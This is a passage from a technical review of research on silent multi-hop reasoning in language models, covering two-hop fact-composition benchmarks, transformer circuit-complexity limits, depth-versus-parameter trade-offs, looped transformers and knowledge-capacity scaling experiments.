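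Larger models scored consistently but only slightly higher. To compare models fairly, Yang and colleagues used only questions for which every model in the comparison knew both facts. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Larger open models also beat smaller ones from the same family. The smallest open model had 12 billion parameters, so these comparisons do not show how much size matters between 1B and 7B. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that internal signs of the first hop get stronger as models grow, while performance on the second hop hardly changes, which may explain the small gains.

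Writing out the steps made a much bigger difference. GPT-4o successfully combined facts it knew in 92.8% of cases when it could write its reasoning and 7.6% when it could not. Larger models gained much more from writing than smaller ones. Telling a model to think silently did not have the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% when the prompt told it to think step by step internally and pointed it to the bridge.

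The most direct evidence about a small model comes from OLMo 7B, whose developers released its training text and 557 snapshots of the model taken during training. This let Yang and colleagues search the actual training data. They found 110 questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point, the subject and answer never appeared together in the training text, and the model's answers never seemed to be guesses. The model answered 13 of these questions correctly in at least one snapshot. This is a generous standard, but in 12 of the 13 cases the model answered the combined question correctly only after it had learned both separate facts. A shortcut would not require both facts, so this timing suggests that a 7B model sometimes combines them.

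### Exposure during training

If a model's training data has more examples of combining facts about countries than facts about years, the difference in scores may come from that data and have little to do with the model's size. Researchers can study this by training models on invented facts, because they then control all the training data about those facts.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents. They succeeded when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt, or when one was a real fact they had learned in earlier training. A model might therefore answer a real-world question correctly only because it had read both facts together. SOCRATES largely avoids this problem because a document that states both facts normally names the subject and the answer, and the filter removes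 questions for which such a document exists.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all of the training data by training GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has a birthday, a university, an employer and other details, as well as one friend and one enemy. They worded each biography in five ways so that the models would learn the facts reliably. A typical two-hop question asks for the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend.

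The researchers split the people into two groups, keeping each person in the same group as their friends and enemies. For the exposed group, the training text also included combined facts, either explicit statements that name the friend or implicit ones that do not. For the held-out group, the models saw only the separate biographies. The researchers then trained each model further on two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. They tried nine kinds of added text, some in ordinary sentences and some as database entries that list a subject, a relation and an object. The table shows five of the nine.

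| Added text about the exposed group | Exposed, two-hop | Held-out, one-hop | Held-out, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as database entries | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Explicit sentences | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Implicit sentences | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Implicit database entries | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Explicit and implicit, both formats | 76% | 82% | 1% |

The models learned to answer two-hop questions about exposed people, but this ability never transferred to the held-out group. Some of the added text made the models worse at recalling facts about held-out people, which would also lower their two-hop scores. But forgetting cannot explain the bottom row, where the model still recalled 82% of the single facts and answered 1% of the two-hop questions correctly. A Llama-style model of similar size showed nearly the same pattern.

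Even the 76% may not reflect much reasoning. An implicit statement gives the birthday of someone's friend directly, so a model can store it as another fact about that person. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. The three-hop scores are consistent with this conclusion, since they stayed at 1% or 2% even for the exposed group.

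Karmim and colleagues found that size made no difference over the range they tested. Without the added text, GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters answered 93% to 94% of one-hop questions about held-out people and 1% of two-hop questions. They argue that the gap comes from missing exposure during training, which extra parameters cannot make up for. Their results support this for models below a billion parameters, but the evidence for larger models is mainly the older GPT-3 result, which used questions that models could answer through shortcuts.

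Their two groups are also more separate than anything in ordinary text, because neither fact behind a held-out question ever appeared in a combined statement. A real model's training text may never link a particular university to its country's anthem, but it probably combines that anthem with other facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* summarises earlier work which found that a model can combine a new first fact with a second fact it has already used as a second hop. Training text may use facts about countries this way more often than facts about years.

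### Two, three and four hops in newer models

Scores on two-hop questions have risen a lot since SOCRATES, at least among the largest commercial models. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), built questions from facts unlikely to appear together. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He designed the questions so that a model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer immediately.

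Greenblatt also tested the effect of adding filler (text with no useful content) after the question. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini scores are less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked a response wrong if it showed reasoning, but some reasoning could have stayed hidden. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores.

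In Greenblatt's other experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, so missing facts explain very few of its failures. When he put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So it could follow a chain of lookups within the prompt, and had trouble mainly when it had to recall the facts.

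Models did much better when they could recall several facts at once than when they had to recall them in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death, but only 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it must add them before it can look up the element.

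The gain from filler is harder to explain. Like any longer prompt, filler allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. It may help the model recall facts more reliably or try several possibilities at once. In 2022, adding a row of dots did not improve LaMDA 137B's scores on word problems, so whether filler helps seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on the task.

Another way to measure silent reasoning is to ask how long a problem would take a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* applies it to easy mathematics problems that the model must answer without writing any steps. The method fits a curve of roughly this form to the model's successes and failures:

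$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how quickly success falls off on longer problems, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half. The human times in this study are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical participant in the AIME mathematics competition would take. If every estimate is twice the true time, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. If the estimates are too long only for the harder problems, they exaggerate the progress of the models that can solve those problems.

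Developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts, so we cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training in these models' two-hop scores or time horizons. Newer models also do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4 beat its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, on Greenblatt's two-hop questions.

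## What theory says about depth and parameters

Comparisons between released models rarely separate the effects of size and training, because developers change both at once. Theorists avoid this problem by asking what a transformer with a given number of layers could compute with the best possible parameters, whether or not training would find them. If no choice of parameters solves a problem, training cannot make that transformer solve it.

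### What one pass cannot compute

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of moves, each of which rotates three of the cups among their places. The task is to say where every cup ends up. The order of the moves matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. A person would work out the cups' new positions after each move.

A transformer that answers immediately almost certainly cannot do this for lists of every length, however good its parameters are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain why in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They consider a transformer with a fixed number of layers that reads $n$ tokens and stores each number in about $\log n$ bits, just enough to represent a position in the input. For every input length, some Boolean circuit gives the same output as this transformer. The circuit's depth stays constant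 as $n$ grows, and its number of gates grows only polynomially. Its gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most complexity theorists believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ does not contain all of $\mathsf{NC}^1$, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every fixed-depth transformer fails on the cup problem once the list is long enough. If a similar conjecture holds, fixed-depth transformers also can't reliably decide whether a path connects two points in a large enough network, which is a general form of multi-hop reasoning.

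Some problems that look sequential can be solved in parallel. Checking whether a string contains an odd number of ones is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, because majority gates can count the ones and the order of the digits doesn't matter, even though a person might go through the string digit by digit.

Making the model wider does not remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even if its width grows polynomially with input length. Adding parameters this way would therefore never produce a model that solves the cup problem for every length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

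### What written steps add

Let $t(n)$ be the number of tokens a model writes before it answers an input of length $n$, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that transformers can solve this way. In the 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}$ stands for the problems a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about that many steps. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left side holds because a transformer can simulate one step of the machine with each token it writes. Each token records what the machine changed, and attention heads look up earlier tokens to recover the contents of the machine's memory. The right side limits how much the written tokens can add to what the transformer can solve.

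| Tokens written | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still at most $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | The cup problem, and any other that needs only a fixed number of memory states |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

(The second row uses a stronger bound from the 2025 paper.)

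This table does not include parameter count. For any problem in $\mathsf{P}$, a single transformer of fixed size can solve inputs of every length if it writes enough intermediate tokens, although its numerical precision has to increase slowly with input length. A longer chain of the same kind of step does not require a larger transformer, though a more complicated procedure may.

The proof uses an idealised transformer. Its attention heads attend only to the highest-scoring positions, its normalisation step differs slightly from the usual one, and it never makes a mistake. The theorem therefore rules out a size limit that comes from the architecture, but a small model's errors may still add up over a long chain.

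### Eight hops in three rounds

A fixed number of layers can follow a longer chain of facts than one might expect when the facts are in the prompt. Suppose a prompt states that A's manager is B, B's manager is C, and so on up to H, whose manager is I. The question is who is eight levels above A. Following the chain one manager at a time takes eight sequential lookups.

A method called pointer doubling needs only three rounds. Each person starts with a pointer to their manager. In each round, everyone replaces their pointer with the one held by the person they point to.

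| Round | A points to | That person points to | A's new pointer | Levels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | C | 2 |
| 2 | C | E | E | 4 |
| 3 | E | I | I | 8 |

The shortcut in round 2 works because C updated its pointer from D to E in round 1, while A was updating its own. A transformer can do this because attention works on all positions in parallel. Each position holds one fact, and an attention head copies the pointer from another position.

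Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study how many layers a transformer needs to solve a letter puzzle. One hop means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the previous "a" before the final one is followed by "b", and the last "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". They prove that a transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers can make $k$ hops, so five layers are enough for eight, and that no transformer of limited width can use far fewer layers, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing.

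Transformers also learned these solutions in training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 0.5 to 5 million parameters on strings of 100 letters. Models with four layers handled up to four hops, those with five handled eight, and those with six handled 16, the most tested. The attention patterns in the trained models resembled those in the proof.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use the same doubling to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Point $j$ is within $2^{\ell+1}$ steps of point $i$ if some point $k$ is within $2^{\ell}$ steps of $i$ and $j$ is within $2^{\ell}$ steps of $k$. For a graph of $n$ points, their construction uses $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers. It can therefore handle up to 128 points with 32 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, and up to about 2.1 billion with 80 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 70B.

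These figures show how quickly the reach of a parallel method can grow with depth, but they do not describe what the Llama models can do. The construction adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the prompt as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. Some of its heads also attend to later tokens, which heads in ordinary language models cannot do.

A training experiment in the same paper compares depth and width more directly. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on the cup problem and recorded the longest list for which each design still reached 95% accuracy. With $d$ layers, width $w$ and longest list $n$, the best results fit two lines:

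$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \quad (w = 512), \qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7 \quad (d = 6).$$

Both lines give a limit of about 23 moves for a model with 6 layers and width 512. Doubling the width to 1,024 roughly quadruples the parameters in the layers and raises the limit on this task to about 30. Increasing the depth to 24 layers instead also quadruples those parameters, but raises the limit to about 313.

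### Facts stored in the weights

Pointer doubling works less well when a model has to recall facts from its weights. A fact in the prompt has its own position, where the model can extend it before it is clear whether the fact will be needed. In the Dallas question, the model has to identify Texas before it can look up the capital. It could avoid this wait by retrieving all fifty state capitals in advance, but doing the same for questions in general would mean retrieving a large share of the facts stored in its weights.

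A model could also memorise the combined facts. Suppose it knows a million entities and 100 relations, and every relation applies to every entity. That makes 100 million single facts, 10 billion two-hop facts and a trillion three-hop facts. Memorising all of these isn't feasible, but a model can memorise common combinations, which are the shortcuts that two-hop tests are meant to exclude.

Without such shortcuts, the model has to do the lookups one after another, and each fact has to be stored in a later layer than the one before. If a lookup took eight layers, for example, a 32-layer model could chain at most four and an 80-layer model at most ten. The maximum number of hops grows in proportion to depth, whereas with pointer doubling it grows exponentially.

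The layer where a fact is stored also matters. If a model stores the capital of Texas only in layer 10, it can use that fact when the question names Texas, but not if it doesn't identify Texas until layer 15. To use every fact at either hop, the model would need an early and a late copy of each. Extra copies take up parameters, so parameter count could limit silent reasoning even when depth is sufficient. If the model writes "Texas" first, one copy is enough, because the next pass starts again at the first layer.

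This argument comes from the architecture, and none of the theorems above covers it. But it fits experiments that Pan and colleagues survey, in which some multi-hop tasks required a minimum number of layers. It also fits Greenblatt's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 chained facts far better when they were in the prompt.

### How slowly depth grows with size

Most of a transformer's parameters sit in matrices whose size grows with the square of its width. With $L$ layers of width $D$, the parameter count $P$ is therefore roughly proportional to $L D^2$. If a developer increases depth and width in the same proportion, depth grows only as the cube root of $P$:

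$$P \propto L D^2, \quad D \propto L \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \propto P^{1/3}.$$

Published configurations from Google and Meta are close to this pattern:

| Model | Layers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 |

The largest Llama model has about 51 times as many parameters as the 8B model and 3.9 times as many layers, which is close to the cube root of 51 (3.7).

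Layer count is a crude measure, because a layer can contain more or fewer operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of them that a model can carry out without producing something a person could read. Formally, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so they calculate upper bounds from the architecture:

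| Model | Bound for a prompt of $T$ tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Prompt length barely affects these bounds. Even the longest prompt that the 1B model accepts adds only 120 operations in sequence.

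A model can have more parameters but a lower bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also applied an automatic calculator to a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLPs in a layer. The design has 28 layers and 91 billion parameters, of which it uses about 11 billion per token. Its calculated bound was 4,096, compared with 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B. The prompt was shorter for the larger design, but prompt length has too small an effect to explain the difference.

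*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the measure with a more specific rule for what counts as readable. In openly released models, this variant closely tracks layer count, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If other developers' models are similar, greater depth is unlikely to explain most of the rise in silent two-hop scores since GPT-4.

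The theory predicts that small models are modestly worse at silent reasoning, and that the gap changes gradually with size. By layer count alone, Llama 3.1 70B could chain at most 2.5 times as many recalled facts as the 8B model. When the facts are in the prompt, even 26 layers should be plenty for a handful of hops. Nothing in the theory suggests a threshold between one and seven billion parameters.

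### Gaining depth by reusing layers

Developers can also increase depth independently of parameter count, as *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) points out. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, feeding each run's output into the next. Four layers looped six times have the depth of a 24-layer model with a sixth of its layer parameters. Looping does not save computation, since the model still runs 24 layers for every token.

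In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) used looped models to test whether reasoning needs parameters or only depth. They first trained small models on artificial tasks, without written steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Full-depth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
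| 32 hops in a letter puzzle | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| Symbolic arithmetic problems | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

The looped layer matched models with six to twelve times as many layer parameters, so these tasks require depth but few parameters. Looping suits all three tasks because they repeat similar operations and the prompt contains everything the model needs.

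Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The full model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The "reasoning exercises" column covers puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?".

| Model | Facts from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
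| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

Looping closed about half of the gap to the full model on recalled facts and about three quarters on word problems. On the reasoning exercises, the looped model did better than the full one. This supports the idea that knowledge depends more on parameters and reasoning more on depth. It is cleaner evidence than a comparison of released models because these models were trained on the same data.

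Applying similar operations repeatedly seems to help in itself, apart from any effect of depth. In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers and all the parameters, but added a penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers to become similar. With a strong penalty, the score on word problems rose from 29.3 to between 31.0 and 36.4, depending on the block size, although the models were no deeper than the original.

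A looped model resembles a model that writes out its steps, since both run the same layers again on their earlier results. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can simulate $T$ written steps with $T$ loops. Each loop also lets the model use every stored fact again, so looping might remedy two-hop failures.

Depth can be harder to measure when a model makes repeated passes. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma 4 models, writes text by revising many tokens at once over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound on its opaque serial depth of 608,016 if the information passed between revisions is unreadable, and 23,571 if it is readable. The bound for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model is 21,235.

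### What the theorems leave open

The limits on a single pass apply to inputs that grow without bound. They do not determine whether a 3B model can take five reasoning steps, because a transformer with enough layers can solve problems of any fixed short length. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on the cup problem without letting them write any steps. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers correctly tracked about 8, 30 and 110 moves. Four layers were therefore enough to track more moves than the six-layer model in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment, which reached about 23, so the number of steps a given depth allows depends partly on training.

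He and colleagues also tried a different set of moves, for which a circuit of fixed depth can solve lists of any length. On lists of 128 moves, their four-layer models scored only 25%, the accuracy they would get by working out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest. The researchers attribute this to training failing to find the full solution. But the theory guarantees a solution only at some fixed depth, which could be more than four layers.

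The same study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a version of the cup problem in words. The models had to name an object's orientation after 4 to 16 rotations, and the prompt listed the effect of every rotation. Without written reasoning, none scored above 3%, and guessing would give 1.7%. With written reasoning, the 32B model scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight.

He and colleagues present these results as confirmation of their theory, but the theory does not explain why the Qwen3 models failed on four rotations. Those models have many more layers than He and colleagues' own four-layer models, which tracked about 30 moves. The Qwen3 models also did just as badly on variants that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. They had to look up unfamiliar orientations in a long list several times in a row without writing out the steps, which they had probably never learned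 to do. On short problems like these, a model's training is more likely to be the obstacle than its depth.

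## Training models of different sizes from scratch

Researchers who train their own models can use the same data for every size and control how often each fact appears. But these experiments are less realistic, because most of the models have well under a billion parameters and many were trained without any ordinary text.

### The cost of storing a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random. The information in a random choice is easy to calculate. Recording which of 300 universities a person attended takes $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2, bits, and recording which of 67,200 birth dates they have takes about 16. To estimate how much a model had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits in all the facts and subtracted the uncertainty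 that remained in the model's predictions.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, whatever their depth or width, but only about 1 bit after 100 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits, so the figure depends on the experiment. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

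When seven eighths of the training tokens came from worthless text and the models saw each useful fact only 100 times, their capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Ordinary training data also contains such text, so a real 7B model may hold far fewer facts than its size allows.

### Silent two-hop answers need each fact twice

Researchers can use the 2-bit figure to infer how a model answers two-hop questions. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, linked each person to others through 17 relationships such as "mother" and "boss", and trained models on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?"

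A model could answer such questions in several ways, and each requires a different amount of storage. With 1,000 people, naming one person takes about 10 bits, so the 17 relationships of each person come to these totals:

| Method | What the model stores | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Use one lookup twice | Each fact once | 170 |
| Use two separate lookups | Each fact twice | 340 |
| Memorise every combination | Each two-hop answer | 2,900 |

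The full count also includes people's names and four properties, such as birth city. For $N$ people it is

$$E = N\log_2 N_0 + c\,N\sum_{a}\log_2 |V_a|,$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $|V_a|$ is the number of possible values for attribute $a$, and $c$ is 1, 2 or 17 depending on the method.

Johnston and colleagues trained four-layer models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters until they had almost stopped improving. For each method the models might be using to answer, they converted accuracy into bits learned and checked which conversion best matched a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. When the models answered without writing the intermediate person first, the results fit storing two copies of each fact far better than the alternatives. When the models did write that person first, they learned more than they could have stored with two copies, and the results were close to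 those expected with one copy.

The pattern of mistakes also pointed to two copies. Every model saw every fact as a one-hop question during training, but the researchers kept some facts out of the first or second position in two-hop questions. If a model had learned who Alice's boss is but had never seen that fact used as a second hop, it failed on "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" when Bob's mother was Alice. It could answer new combinations if both facts had appeared in the right positions during training. This would also explain why Karmim and colleagues' models failed on held-out people, whose facts had never appeared in any two-hop question.

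Writing out the intermediate person lets a model use the same stored fact at either hop, but the models that wrote their steps generalised less well than this suggests. They always handled facts that were left out of the second hop during training, but never people who were left out of the first hop. Models can evidently store facts efficiently without learning to use them at every hop.

The capacity evidence also has weak points. On one-hop questions alone, these models reached only 1.6 bits per parameter, and deeper models with 12 layers gave less consistent results. Simple classifiers, called probes, trained to read the intermediate person from the hidden states could recover little, even in models that appeared to use two lookups. Either the models encoded the person in a form these probes could not read, or the two-copy account is incomplete.

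If larger models also need two copies of each fact, a 7B model could hold only 7 billion bits of facts usable at either hop, instead of 14 billion. Three silent hops would presumably require three copies. This limit would tighten gradually as models get smaller, but would apply to large models too.

In one experiment, limited capacity did stop small models from learning to combine facts. Johnston and colleagues cut the number of relationships from 17 to 4 while still training on ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. With fewer possible combinations, each two-hop question came up more often, so memorising its answer reduced the total training error 2.5 times as much as learning a single fact. The models memorised two-hop answers until they ran out of capacity, and never learned the single facts needed to work them out. They would have scored better by combining facts, and by the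 researchers' estimate they had enough parameters to do so.

### Inferring facts that were never in the training data

Johnston's models were trained on two-hop questions. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on single facts and tested whether they could deduce new ones. The facts formed a knowledge graph, a network in which entities are points and relations are labelled links. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, a model might infer that A is C's grandfather without having seen that fact.

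To build each graph, the researchers generated random rules of this kind, with two to four steps. They then added entities one at a time, favoring links to entities that already had many links, as in real networks. The largest artificial graphs had 10,000 entities, 100 types of relation and 100,000 facts. The researchers included some facts that followed from the rules in the training data, so that a model could learn the pattern, and held back others for the test. Every held-out fact followed from facts in the training data.

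Each of the 1,000 test questions gave an entity and a relation, and the model had to choose the right second entity from ten options, so guessing would score 10%. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced all names with random numbers, so that a fact looked like (1254, 22, 765). They trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

Larger models always fitted the training facts better. On held-out facts, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse because the larger models were overfitting. If training stopped at the right moment, a large model could match the best smaller one, but it did no better.

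Wang and colleagues therefore define the optimal size as the smallest one that can reach the best result. Let $\ell(N)$ be the lowest test error that any model with $N$ parameters reaches at any point in training. For a small tolerance $\epsilon$, the optimal size for graph $G$ is

$$N^*(G) = \min\{N : \ell(N) \le \ell_{\min} + \epsilon\},$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest error at any size. This is a minimum size for the best achievable performance, which may be far from perfect. A model slightly below $N^*$ does slightly worse, so the definition does not imply that reasoning suddenly fails below some size.

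The optimal model size grew when the graph had more facts, more entities or more types of relation. Increasing the number of rules from 5 to 50 affected accuracy but barely changed the optimal size. So a model seems to use most of its parameters to store the facts it has to search, and few to store the rules. This is close to Xu and colleagues' hypothesis about VibeThinker-3B, that reasoning skills take far fewer parameters than broad knowledge.

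### Graph search entropy

To predict the optimal size, Wang and colleagues needed a single measure of how complicated a graph is. They imagine someone wandering from entity to entity along the links, and ask how hard it is to predict the next step. Their measure, graph search entropy, is

$$H(G) = N_e\left(\log_2 \lambda + H^r(G)\right).$$

$N_e$ is the number of entities. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the links, with $A_{ik}=1$ if one leads from entity $i$ to entity $k$, and $\lambda$ is its largest eigenvalue. This is roughly the number of choices at each step, so $\log_2\lambda$ measures, in bits, the uncertainty about which entity comes next. $H^r(G)$ measures the uncertainty about the type of link:

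$$H^r(G) = -\sum_i \rho_i \sum_j S^r_{ij}\log_2 S^r_{ij}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the share of time the walker spends at entity $i$, and $S^r_{ij}$ is the probability of leaving $i$ by a link of type $j$. Both come from the least predictable walk on the graph. If $\psi$ is the eigenvector for $\lambda$, then $\rho_i$ is proportional to $\psi_i^2$, and the walker moves from $i$ to $k$ with probability $A_{ik}\psi_k/(\lambda\psi_i)$. Adding these probabilities over all links of type $j$ from $i$ gives $S^r_{ij}$.

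Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, each with eight incoming and eight outgoing links, and the outgoing links include two of each of four types. All the choices are equally likely, so $\lambda = 8$, the next entity contributes 3 bits, and the link type contributes 2. The total is 5 bits per entity, or 50,000 bits for the graph.

Across the artificial graphs, the optimal model size rose roughly linearly with graph search entropy ($R^2 = 0.85$). Each additional bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. If every entity in the example had 16 links each way instead of eight, with the same mix of types, the next entity would contribute 4 bits instead of 3. The graph's entropy would rise by 10,000 bits, and the optimal size by about 1.24 million parameters. The slope alone doesn't give the total optimal size, because the line need not pass through zero.

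Wang and colleagues checked the line against FB15K-237, a graph of 310,116 real-world facts about 14,505 entities. The optimal model size they observed was very close to the line's prediction. They had not used this graph to fit the line, so the match is encouraging, but it is a single check, and they again replaced the names with random numbers.

### Why reasoning does not cost 250 times as much as memory

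Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter is 250 times Wang and colleagues' 0.008, but the two studies count different things. The ratio therefore doesn't show that a model needs 250 times as many parameters to reason about a fact as to store it. Adding one more entity to the example graph illustrates how the counts differ.

Under Allen-Zhu and Li's method, the entity's eight outgoing links are eight facts, each naming one of 10,000 entities. Each fact takes 13.3 bits, so the eight take about 106 bits, or 53 parameters at two bits per parameter. Graph search entropy assigns the same entity only 5 bits, for which the fitted line gives 620 parameters. By this comparison, reasoning needs about 12 times as many parameters as storage. The rest of the 250-fold difference in parameters per bit arises because the two methods count different numbers of bits for the same entity.

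Even the factor of 12 may be too high. Wang and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each, so each fact in a 100,000-fact graph appeared about 100 times. After that many exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter, which would reduce the factor to about 6.

The two terms in graph search entropy also overlap. If only one link joins two entities, the next entity determines the type of link, but the formula counts both. $H(G)$ is better understood as a score for a graph's complexity than as the amount of information a model has to store.

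### How far the law applies to ordinary language models

Random numbers make the task harder in one respect because they lack the patterns of ordinary text, where a name such as "University of Washington" hints at a location and similar entities have similar descriptions. Wang and colleagues argue that models could use these patterns to save parameters, so their law should overestimate the size needed. That is plausible for the facts themselves, but a model of ordinary text must also learn grammar, style and many ways of stating each fact, none of which it needs for random numbers. When the researchers wrote FB15K-237 out as sentences, the results were too noisy to identify a clear optimal size.

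A more basic doubt about the ten-option test is that a model may do well on it without deducing anything. The wrong options are random entities, and many of them may never appear in training as the answer to that type of relation. If only a tenth of all entities did, a model could score about 65% by ruling out the others and guessing among the remaining options. Accuracy rose when the graphs had more types of relation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the additional types made the rules easier to identify, but the additional types could also have made wrong options easier to rule out. Drawing the wrong options only from entities that fit the relation would help to separate these explanations.

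Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the optimal size grows in proportion to graph search entropy. In part of the proof, they construct a one-layer transformer that stores a set of likely answers for each starting entity and looks them up without intermediate steps. The theorem therefore supports the link between data complexity and size, but it doesn't show that a model of the optimal size contains a multi-step circuit.

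The U-shaped curve appeared only after many passes over the same facts, so there is little reason to expect a 7B model to reason worse than a 3B one after ordinary training. With shorter training, the best-performing model was larger, so a developer who makes fewer passes over the data might need more than 124 parameters per bit.

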